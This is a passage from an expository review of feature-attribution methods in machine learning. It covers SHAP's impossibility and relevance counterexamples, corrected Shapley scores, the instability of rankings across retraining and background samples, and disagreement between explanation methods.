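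If linearity is also required, the three properties nearly determine the scores for any smooth model that is close to linear. The scores equal the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, for methods whose scores change only moderately when the model changes slightly, this remainder is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature. The remainder is zero for a linear model, so all methods with these properties give it the same scores. The more the model curves, the more their scores can differ.

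### Why an exact total can hide what the model does

Kumar and colleagues also give an example of a correct score that would mislead a reader. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a standard normal distribution, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the feature's score is +2. Because the score is positive and x is above average, this person might try to raise x further. But the output is already at its maximum, so any change to x would lower it.

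Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of failure is general. A model with one feature, t, shows why. Suppose the background data contain 0 and 2 equally often, and the case being explained has t = 1. The only score that satisfies completeness is then f(1) minus the average of f(0) and f(2). The table applies this formula to five models. The two "bent line" models connect the listed points with straight segments.

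| Model | f(1) | Average of f(0) and f(2) | Score | Effect of raising t slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) = t | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |
| f(t) = 2 − t | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output falls |
| f(t) = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Bent line through (0, 0), (0.5, 2) and (2, 0) | 4/3 | 0 | +4/3 | Output falls |
| Bent line through (0, 0), (1.5, 2) and (2, 0) | 4/3 | 0 | +4/3 | Output rises |

The first three models have the same prediction, baseline output and score, but they respond to t in three different ways. So a feature can matter even if its score is zero, and a feature with a large positive score can have an effect in either direction. Marginal and conditional SHAP both give these scores because there is no other feature for t to correlate with.

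### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a test, much like a medical test. The user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near one input, such as "Does the output rise if t goes up slightly?", and answers it from the scores alone. Two numbers describe how well this works in the worst case:

- Sensitivity is the probability that the test gives "yes" for a model whose true answer is yes, taking the model for which that probability is lowest.
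- Specificity is the probability that the test gives "no" for a model whose true answer is no, again taking the model for which it is lowest.

A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and guesses "yes" 70% of the time achieves a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Guessing at any other rate also gives a sum of 1. The theorem states that every test based on the scores of a complete and linear method has

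sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

so none can guarantee better results than guessing. "Linear" has a narrow meaning here: when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP both qualify. Conditional SHAP generally does not, unless the features are independent.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with very different outputs elsewhere, which Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily achieve. Some of the baseline data must also lie outside the neighbourhood in question. This is normal for SHAP, since background patients usually differ more than slightly from the patient whose prediction is being explained.

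The proof generalises the table:

1. Consider models that are sums of one-feature functions. Linearity isolates the function gᵢ of the feature in question, and completeness then forces its score to be gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the baseline data.
2. Pick two versions of gᵢ near the input, one that makes the true answer "yes" and one that makes it "no".
3. Away from the input, raise or lower each version's outputs on the baseline data until both versions have the same score. The neighbourhood stays as it was, so the true answers don't change.
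4. Keep all the other features' functions identical. Both models now have the same full list of scores, and the test must give "yes" with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which sum to 1.

The theorem concerns what users can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Some later accounts misstate it, including Sarpong and Commey's, which describes it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so the two are compatible. The theorem also doesn't imply that such scores are random, since anyone can calculate them exactly and get the same answer each time.

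### Experiments with trained networks

A proof that a test fails on some models doesn't show that it fails on ordinary ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also evaluated attribution methods on trained neural networks, using two tasks. The recourse task was to determine which way to move a feature to get a better output. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether the model's output depended on a feature that ought to be irrelevant. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing.

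Bilodeau and colleagues also compared these methods with gradients and LIME, whose scores need not add up to the prediction and which the theorem does not cover. A gradient gives the correct direction for a small enough change by definition, but "small enough" may be smaller than any change the user cares about. Consider the function

f(t) = t − 0.001·sin(3000(t − 1)).

The function never differs from t by more than 0.001, yet its gradient at t = 1 is −2. Anyone relying on that gradient would expect the output to fall as t rises, but over any sizeable distance the output rises. LIME partly avoids this problem by fitting a line over a wider neighbourhood, but its result then depends on the width the user chooses.

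*Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method for large models. Its designers gave up both completeness and linearity because of the theorem. The theorem therefore does not apply to the method, but the method's scores could still be unfaithful.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The theorem is limited because sensitivity and specificity, as Bilodeau and colleagues define them, depend on the least favourable models in a very large class, and a real model may be very different from those. If a hospital has found that SHAP scores predict the effects of input changes in many similar models, it has some reason to trust the scores in the next one.

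But the trust then comes from the hospital's record of checks, and the completeness of the scores adds nothing to it. Using averages instead of worst cases would not always help either. If f(t) = t and f(t) = 2 − t were equally likely, a test based on the score would on average do no better than guessing. The experiments suggest that trained models resemble such pairs often enough to cause trouble.

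### Is local behaviour the wrong standard?

Defenders of SHAP can also reply that it was never meant to describe the effect of a small change. Every row of the table is correct by SHAP's own definition. For f(t) = t, the score is zero because an output of 1 is exactly average. This score is the mean of two comparisons, +1 against the background value 0 and −1 against the background value 2.

This reply succeeds as a defence of the formula, because the scores are faithful to the quantity SHAP defines. But accepting it means conceding that the scores don't show how the prediction responds to small changes, which users do ask about. For example, a rejected loan applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt needs to know how the model's prediction would change if they did. For that purpose, an explanation can be unfaithful even if it is complete and exact.

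A developer can usually answer a question about a model's behaviour by testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once the task is well defined, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

### Do simple models escape?

Günther and colleagues show that restricting the class of models can help. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on a random sample of cases more than the prediction alone does. This requirement is weak, since ruling out some behaviour in one small region is enough.

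If a decision tree can have unlimited depth, the marginal SHAP scores for one case put no limits on its predictions for other cases. The scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the explained case. A deep enough tree can enclose any finite set of other cases in boxes small enough to avoid all those points, and can give any output inside the boxes. Günther and colleagues extend this result to any finite number of explanations.

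SHAP becomes informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so once it has eight different outputs, no leaf is left to adjust. Similarly, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even those with limited steepness, but become informative when how quickly the gradient can change is also limited.

Additive structure alone does not make SHAP informative. If each feature's curve is a tree of unlimited depth, SHAP is again uninformative, even though it gives the exact height of every curve relative to its average. We can't infer the age curve's height at 44 from its height at 43 if the curve can jump anywhere in between.

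Attributions can therefore reveal how a simple model behaves, provided that the user knows the model is simple. For a linear model of one feature, dividing the score by the feature's difference from its mean gives the coefficient. With f(t) = t and a mean of 1, a case with t = 1.5 scores 0.5, and dividing by the difference of 0.5 gives the slope of 1. A user who did not know the model was linear could not infer the slope this way, and even one who did could not infer it from the case t = 1, where both the score and the difference are zero.

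The proof for limited depth is less useful for large models. A boosted model that sums 100 trees of depth 6 would need up to 600 levels if rewritten as a single tree. The proof would then require a sample of more than 2⁶⁰⁰ cases, far more than anyone could collect. A limit on complexity is useful in practice only if it is tight, so a developer of a complex model would need separate evidence that its outputs change smoothly.

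### Using imperfect scores anyway

Many practitioners are less concerned. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post on the Mindful Modeler blog, accepts such criticisms mainly as guidance for research and argues that imperfect methods are still worth using. Günther and colleagues partly agree. They think uninformative explanations may not be a big problem in exploratory work or debugging, where someone misled by a score loses an hour of investigation. They are more worried about safety-critical and legal settings, where people expect to be able to rely on the explanations they receive.

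## When a logically irrelevant feature receives a score

For settings like these, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé want explanations with a logical guarantee. They compared such explanations with exact Shapley values and found that the two often differed on which features mattered. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) concluded that Shapley values are unsuitable wherever explanations must be rigorous.

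### Explanations that guarantee a prediction

Suppose a clinic's software recommends a scan for any patient who has chest pain or has not had a scan this year. Let x1 = 1 mean that the patient has chest pain, and x2 = 1 that the patient has had a scan this year. The software computes "x1 or not x2", where 1 means "scan" and 0 means "no scan". For a patient who has chest pain and has had a scan this year, the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1.

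Chest pain guarantees this output, because the software recommends a scan for everyone who has it. The earlier scan does not, because a patient with an earlier scan and no chest pain gets a 0. In general, a set of features S guarantees the prediction for a case v if

f(x) = f(v) for every input x with xₛ = vₛ.

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of this kind, meaning that the guarantee fails if we drop any feature from it. Here the only one is {x1}. The set {x1, x2} also guarantees the output, but it is not minimal.

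A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) explains that the same features are relevant if we instead use the minimal sets of features that would have to change to get a different prediction. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

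Relevance can differ from case to case. If a patient has had a scan and has no chest pain, the output is 0 and both features are relevant.

### The smallest counterexample

The critics usually calculate average outputs assuming every combination of feature values is equally common. This makes the features independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP give the same scores.

| Known features | Possible inputs | Average output | Output guaranteed? |
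|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 3/4 | No |
| x1 | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| x2 | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1/2 | No |
| x1 and x2 | (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |

If x1 comes first, it adds 1/4 and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 comes first, it subtracts 1/4 and x1 then adds 1/2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 3/8 for x1 and −1/8 for x2, so the earlier scan gets a nonzero score even though it is irrelevant. The two values sum to 1/4, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 3/4.

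### Relevant features that score zero

The review *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, April 2026) gives a stronger example, a model that returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1. For the input (1, 1), only x1 is relevant.

The average output is 3/4 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 5/4 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are known. So x1 adds 1/4 if it comes first and subtracts 1/4 if it comes second, and its score is 0. The irrelevant x2 adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 1/4.

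*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) uses a more general version, in which the two outputs for x1 = 0 are 1 − 6a and 1 + 2a. The score of x1 is still 0, and the score of x2 is a, which can be arbitrarily large. These outputs occur only when x1 = 0, but they still affect the averages, and the impossibility theorem depends on this weakness.

The contributions to a feature's score can also cancel in models with only yes-or-no values. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe a model that returns x1 if x3 = 0 and x2 if x3 = 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the set {x2, x3} is an abductive explanation, so x3 is relevant. Learning x3 raises the average output by 1/4 when only x2 is known, lowers it by 1/4 when only x1 is known, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The two changes cancel, so x3 receives a score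 of zero.

### Irrelevant features that rank first

Another of their models returns 1 only if x4 = 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 equal 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0. The first three values guarantee this, so x4 is irrelevant. But x4 scores 0.17, while each of the others scores −0.12. x4 scores so high because learning that x4 = 1, when nothing else is known, doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8.

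Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such failures occur for any number of features in Boolean functions, whose features and output each take a yes-or-no value. Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four features. In the table, the third column counts a function if the failure occurs for at least one of its 16 possible inputs, and the last column counts each input separately.

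| Failure | Number of features covered by the proofs | Share of four-feature functions | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 3 or more | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 4 or more | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 3 or more | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 4 or more | 1.90% | 0.16% |

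The proof for the first row uses two different Boolean functions, g and h, where h is 1 whenever g is 1. A new feature acts as a switch, so that the model returns g when the switch is 0 and h when it is 1. The proof considers a case where the switch is 1 and both functions give 0. Any feature values that guarantee h = 0 also guarantee g = 0, so the switch is irrelevant. But h has a higher average than g when no feature values are known, and never a lower one when some are known, so the switch gets a positive score.

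These results don't show how often trained models fail in the same way. The percentages give every possible function equal weight, but training does not pick functions at random. The proofs also guarantee few examples for larger numbers of features. With five features, they guarantee that a relevant feature scores zero in at least 14 of about 4.3 billion functions. Huang and Marques-Silva call their lower bounds loose and leave the true frequency open.

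*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that these failures extend beyond Boolean functions to Lipschitz continuous models with numerical inputs. The output of such a model never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

### A different value function

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and replace the value function:

v(S) = 1 if S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

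In the clinic example, the four values become 0, 1, 0 and 1, so chest pain scores 1 and the earlier scan scores 0. In the four-feature example, x1, x2 and x3 score 1/3 each and x4 scores 0. These "corrected SHAP scores" are positive for every relevant feature and zero for every irrelevant one, because adding an irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee. The idea comes from a 1954 measure of voting power by Shapley and Martin Shubik, which credits voters for turning losing coalitions into winning ones.

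For a Boolean classifier that outputs 1, the ordinary value function is the probability that the output stays 1 when only the features in S are fixed. The corrected function keeps a probability of 1 and replaces any lower probability with 0. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) studies a compromise in which fixing a set of features must preserve the prediction with at least a chosen probability.

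The corrected scores lose some information. They are never negative, so they cannot show that the earlier scan counted against a new one. They also sum to 1 instead of to the prediction minus the baseline output, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to them.

For numerical outputs, the user must also decide how close two predictions have to be to count as the same. For the linear model 5·x1 + x2, where each feature is 0 or 1 and the input is (1, 1), ordinary SHAP gives x1 a score of 2.5 and x2 a score of 0.5.

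| Largest difference that counts as the same | Sets that guarantee the output | Corrected scores for x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both features together | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 1 | any set containing x1 | 1 and 0 |
| 5 | either feature, or both | 1/2 and 1/2 |

With a tolerance of 0 or 5, the corrected scores do not show that x1 has five times the effect of x2. With a tolerance of 1, they make x2 appear to have no effect.

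### The cost of corrected scores

*Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that computing exact ordinary SHAP scores for neural networks is #P-hard, which computer scientists regard as even harder than NP-hard. Corrected scores can be hard to compute even where ordinary ones are easy. Exact corrected scores show which features are relevant, so computing them is at least as hard as deciding relevance.

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) shows that deciding whether a feature is relevant is easy for a single decision tree but NP-hard for free binary decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin. A known algorithm computes ordinary SHAP scores for these diagrams efficiently.

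According to Létoffé and colleagues, there was no polynomial-time algorithm for computing exact corrected scores as of April 2026. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores from random orderings of the features. For complex models, it uses only a sample of inputs, such as the training data, to check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. A set passes if no sampled input has the same values for those features but a different prediction.

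This shortcut weakens the guarantee, because a counterexample may exist outside the sample. If a patient shares no exact measurement with any other patient in the sample, each measurement alone appears to guarantee the prediction. All features then get equal scores, as they do when conditional SHAP uses only exact matches. Marques-Silva and colleagues allow users to treat similar values as equal, but this adds another threshold to choose.

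Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets. On images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281. They scored the similarity of the two tools' top-five rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. The average was 0 for the digits and 0.84 for the iris dataset, which has only four features. The iris result shows fairly close agreement, which conflicts with their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools. Low agreement wouldn't show which ranking is better, because the tools estimate different quantities.

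### Two meanings of importance

A defender of SHAP can reply that −1/8 correctly answers a question about average output. The software recommends a scan in three quarters of all possible cases, but in only half of those with an earlier scan. So the earlier scan made a recommendation less likely, and the chest pain overrode that effect. A clinician reviewing the decision might want to know this, but the abductive explanation leaves it out.

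On this view, the dispute is about whether "importance" refers to which facts were enough to guarantee the prediction or to how each fact changes the expected output. The critics quote an early claim by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that a feature with no influence on the prediction scores zero. Both value functions satisfy a version of this claim, but under SHAP's, a feature has influence if it changes the average output.

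In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) study how to assign responsibility for the answers to database queries. They agree that Shapley's axioms can't determine which value function to use. But they side with the critics on irrelevant items, for which they consider a score of zero a very natural requirement. They suggest meeting this requirement another way, by scoring each feature with a weighted sum over the abductive explanations that contain it.

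The reply works well for the clinic example. In the four-feature example, a defender could add that x4's positive score shows it favoured an output of 1, when the actual output was 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this because x4 plays no role in keeping or changing the prediction, but that assumes their definition of a role. Their count of four-feature functions is better evidence. In 11.65% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign for at least one input, so a reader could not use the signs to tell them apart.

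The reply also means accepting that scores depend on the population. If 90% of patients had chest pain and half had already had a scan, independently of each other, the score for the earlier scan would shrink from −1/8 to −1/40, even though the software and the patient were the same. Someone who wants to know only what the software's rule guarantees has good reason to prefer abductive explanations.

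The reply is weakest when a relevant feature scores zero. In the April 2026 example, x1 is the only feature that can change the output by itself, and setting it to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 3/2. The score of 0 is a correct average, but a reader can't infer either fact from it.

Abductive explanations also require a choice about which inputs to consider. The standard definition covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, say that this definition suits independent features but can otherwise produce many redundant explanations. Suppose the model is f = x1, but x1 and x2 are always equal in practice. Under the standard definition, x2 is irrelevant. If we count only possible inputs, x2 becomes relevant because {x2} guarantees the prediction. Marginal and conditional SHAP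 differ on x2 in the same way.

Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The counterexamples justify reassessing studies that took a low score to mean that a feature could not change a prediction. They don't undermine studies that used the scores only to describe how a model's average output shifts as features become known.

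## Checking whether the scores are stable

The disputes so far have mostly concerned exactly calculated scores. In practice, an analyst who runs the same SHAP software twice on the same prediction may get different scores. Scores can also change when the developer retrains the model or the analyst switches to another method. To find out why scores differ, the analyst has to change one thing at a time.

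| Source of variation | Keep the same | Change | Does more computing reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of feature subsets | Model, case and background rows | The SHAP software's random seed | Yes |
| Background sample | Model, case and feature subsets | The rows drawn from the background population | Yes |
| Retraining | Training data, cases and attribution method | The random seed used in training | Only by training more models |
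| Attribution method | Model, case and baseline | The method | No |

### Sampling error and the background sample

In the first worked example, f = 2·x1 + x1·x2, the feature x1 adds 2 to the output if it comes first and 3 if it comes second. Software that samples orders at random averages these 2s and 3s. Its typical error after n orders is 0.5/√n, which is 0.1 for 25 orders and 0.05 for 100, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. Checking the total doesn't reveal this error, because the total is 3 in every order. TreeSHAP avoids sampling orders, and a model with ten features has only 1,024 subsets, so software can try them all.

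The background sample adds its own error. For the model f = x1, marginal SHAP gives x1 a score equal to its value minus its background average. If x1 has a standard deviation of 1, its average over 100 random rows typically differs from the population average by 0.1, and the score is wrong by the same amount.

These errors can change which feature ranks first. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times, with a new sample of 100 background rows each time. For a neural network trained on part of a dataset of 45,000 credit records with ten features each, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs for the same model and borrower. A method that picks more representative background rows reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. Hwang and colleagues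 caution that they did not fully separate the effects of background choice and subset sampling. But their budget of 1,024 subsets was enough to cover all the subsets of ten features, so the background is the likelier cause in the credit example.

The choice of stability measure also matters. When Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of scores, almost no comparison exceeded their threshold for instability. When they compared the top three features instead, between 10% and 65% of comparisons on the credit data exceeded it, depending on the model and the sampling method. If two features score 0.051 and 0.050, a change of 0.002 hardly affects the distance but can reverse their order. This also helps explain why confident predictions did not always have stable explanations.

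One popular shortcut replaces the background data with a few cluster centres. This made the scores much more repeatable, but it changed the population with which SHAP compares each case. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random background samples.

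### Why retraining reorders correlated features

Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal and average zero. Every model of the form

f = a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2

then makes the same predictions, whatever the value of a. When both features equal 1, marginal SHAP gives them scores of a and 1 − a. A model with a = 0.6 ranks x1 first and a model with a = 0.4 ranks x2 first. The data cannot favour either model, so the ranking depends on accidents of training, such as the random seed.

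Some kinds of model exaggerate these accidents. A boosted model builds its trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors. If the first tree uses x1, it removes much of the signal that x2 also carries, so later trees gain less from using x2. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) derives an idealised ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the importance of the favoured feature and that of another with correlation ρ, which gives 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. In the paper's simulations, the favoured feature was used only about 2.0 times as often when each tree made a single split, and 1.3 times as often when trees were three levels deep, so the formula is a rough guide at best. A lasso model may drop one of the two features. A random forest trains its trees separately and spreads importance more equally between the features, but two nearly equal scores can still swap places.

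### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance, such as their average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

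"Complete" here does not refer to scores adding up to the prediction. "Faithful" also has a narrower meaning than usual, because the scores are taken as given and need not describe the model's behaviour correctly.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, there is one model in which the first scores higher and another in which the second does. The property is of interest when both models are about equally accurate.

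Suppose that j and k are two such features, and that j scores higher than k in one model and lower in another. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must then keep that order for both models, so it is not faithful to the model in which k scores higher. Therefore no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

The proof uses nothing specific to SHAP, so switching to another attribution method helps only if equally good models agree under that method. The proof depends almost entirely on the Rashomon property, which correlation alone does not guarantee. Caraker and colleagues argue that the property holds when the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Each ordering of the two features is then equally likely, so two independently trained models disagree half the time.

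Highly correlated features are rarely interchangeable in real data. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees to predict whether students would answer a question correctly. Two of their features had a correlation of 0.92, but one had more than twice the average SHAP value of the other. Rankings of all 13 features had correlations of at least 0.99 across random seeds and splits of the data. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence of stability because the splits overlapped, but it shows that correlated features need not produce an unstable ranking.

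### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues measure instability by the flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that rank two features in opposite orders. They trained 50 boosted models on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features. Two measures of the size of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but a larger difference in importance, had a flip rate of 2%.

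Of the 435 pairs of features, 37% had a flip rate above 10%. But each model in that experiment also had its own test cases, so some of the flips came from explaining different patients. When every model had the same training data and test cases, the share fell to 23%. Caraker and colleagues also report instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

For neural networks on the same cancer data, 87% of pairs were unstable across 20 retrained models. Keeping one network and changing only the background sample made far fewer pairs unstable, 11% with 50 background rows and 4% with 200. The background sample may have mattered less here than in the credit example because the cancer rankings average over many patients, which cancels much of the noise in individual explanations. Hwang and colleagues found that dataset size also mattered, with retraining usually causing more disagreement on small datasets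 and rerunning the explainer causing more on large ones.

### Averaging over an ensemble

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training M models with different seeds and averaging each feature's importance across them, a method they call DASH. The variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/M. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 within groups, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%.

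Convergence can be slow when two features are almost equally important. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was 44.8% with one model, 29.8% with 25 and zero with 50. The zero means little because only 50 models existed, so every ensemble of 50 was the same. Caraker and colleagues' own formula implies that this pair needs about 120 models to reduce the flip rate to 5%.

An ensemble gives up completeness, since it should report interchangeable features as tied. Exact ties are unlikely with a finite number of models, so Caraker and colleagues use a test:

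Z = |average difference in importance| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M).

They treat a pair as tied if Z is below 1.96. Passing the test shows only that the average order is clear. With 25 models and Z exactly 1.96, about 35% of individual models would reverse the order if the differences were normally distributed.

Averaging also makes the scores describe what a training procedure tends to produce, whereas a rejected loan applicant was judged by one particular model. If that model relies on income and a retrained version relies on the ratio of debt to income, their different scores may both be correct. The two models could treat an applicant with a high income and large debts differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly reports that models can agree in their predictions without agreeing in their explanations, and concludes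 that equally good models are not always interchangeable. For debugging or contesting a decision, the deployed model's own scores are the relevant ones, even if retraining would change them.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this issue in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared mainly about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

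Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top k features in two lists by the share that appear in both, and the share that also match in rank, in sign, or in both rank and sign. The other two compare how the lists order a chosen set of features, using either rank correlation or the share of pairs in the same order.

They applied these measures to six methods. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For images divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001. On data about criminal defendants, some of the apparent agreement was unavoidable because they compared the top five of only seven features, and any two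 such lists share at least three.

In 86% of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either settled disagreements between explanation methods by arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later added agreement between methods to the training objective. This may spare users some confusion, but two methods that agree can still both be misleading.

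*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) ranks 12 features by SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy from shuffling one feature's values among patients. The introduction gives the highest rank correlation between methods as about 0.11, but the results give 0.24 for SHAP and LIME, 0.15 for permutation importance and LIME, and −0.46 for SHAP and permutation importance. The p-value reported with the 0.24 is 0.737, which matches a correlation of 0.11 across 12 features, so the paper may mix two versions of the analysis.

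Both figures are weak evidence of a general pattern because each correlation has a sample size of only 12, the number of features. The study's 353,680 patient records don't increase that sample size. At that size, a correlation must reach about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant, and a measured value of 0.24 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.4 to 0.7.

The study does show large differences on some features. High blood pressure ranked first under SHAP, eighth under LIME and last under permutation importance. These ranks can all be right, because the methods measure different things. A model may use blood pressure yet lose little accuracy without it, if cholesterol and other features carry similar information. Kishore and Navaneethan also filled in missing blood sugar measurements with the median for most patients, so shuffling that feature changed little.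 The comparison cannot show which method is most faithful, or whether any would give different results if rerun.

### A reliability index and what it leaves out

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a single scale for several kinds of stability. Their Explanation Reliability Index is

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ),

where Δ is the average distance between an explanation and the explanations obtained after small changes. An index of 1 means that nothing moved. Their four axioms require explanations to stay nearly the same after:

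1. small changes to the input;
2. merging features that carry the same information;
3. small updates to the model;
4. small shifts in the population.

According to Sengupta and colleagues, SHAP violates the second and fourth axioms. The second axiom fails in the earlier example of a model that multiplies A and B, where adding an exact copy of B changed their conditional SHAP scores from 1/2 each to 2/3 for A and 1/6 for B. These two pairs of scores are about 0.37 apart, so a simple version of the test that only deletes the copy gives an index of about 0.73.

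A violation of the fourth axiom is harder to interpret. SHAP compares a case with a population, so a score may change because the comparison has changed.

The index also depends on units. A distance of 0.1 on a probability scale gives an index of 0.91, but the same distance expressed as 10 percentage points gives 0.09. A method that returned the same scores for every patient and every model would get a perfect 1. The index therefore cannot replace tests of faithfulness, and Sengupta and colleagues present it as a complement to them.

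Padi and colleagues found that one of their datasets listed some answers several times, which leaked the correct prediction into a feature meant to record a student's recent accuracy. That feature ranked first of 13, but fell to fifth after they removed the duplicates. Rerunning would not have fixed the error, because the leak was in the source file and would have affected every model trained on it. The feature's high score may have been faithful to those models, but it was misleading about how students learn.

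### What to report

The right checks depend on the claim. To describe a deployed model, an analyst should keep the model fixed, rerun the explainer with new seeds and background samples, and increase both sample sizes until the conclusions stop changing. To claim that a feature generally matters for predicting a disease, the analyst should also retrain the model several times and use the same test cases each time.

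Each score should come with an interval and a note of what varied between runs. An interval from 20 runs of the explainer on one model does not show how much the scores would change if the model were retrained. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* (Yang and Liu, 2026) recommends bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on resampled data, to get intervals for individual patients' SHAP values in cancer models. *RoSHAP* (2026) uses the bootstrap to rank features by how consistently they receive large scores, but leaves randomness in model training to future work.

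Yang and Liu also recommend grouping highly correlated features. In the model a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2, the two scores sum to 1 for every value of a, so the group's total is stable even though the split between the features is arbitrary. The analyst should say whether the total is a sum of separate scores or comes from treating the group as one feature, since the two can differ. For the breast cancer models, a useful note would be: "Worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98, and their ranking reversed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. They are best treated as one group."

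## Testing attributions by changing the input

Attribution scores that stay the same from run to run can still misdescribe the model. A more direct check is to change some features, rerun the model and see whether the output changes as the scores imply. Researchers have built several tests on this idea, but the results sometimes differ on which of two explanations is more faithful.

### The main tests

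*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests for image heatmaps. The deletion test removes pixels from highest-scored to lowest and plots the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the heatmap is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

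The first worked example, f = 2·x1 + x1·x2 with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), can be worked out by hand. To calculate the areas given below, we join the outputs with straight lines and treat the full set of features as a width of 1.

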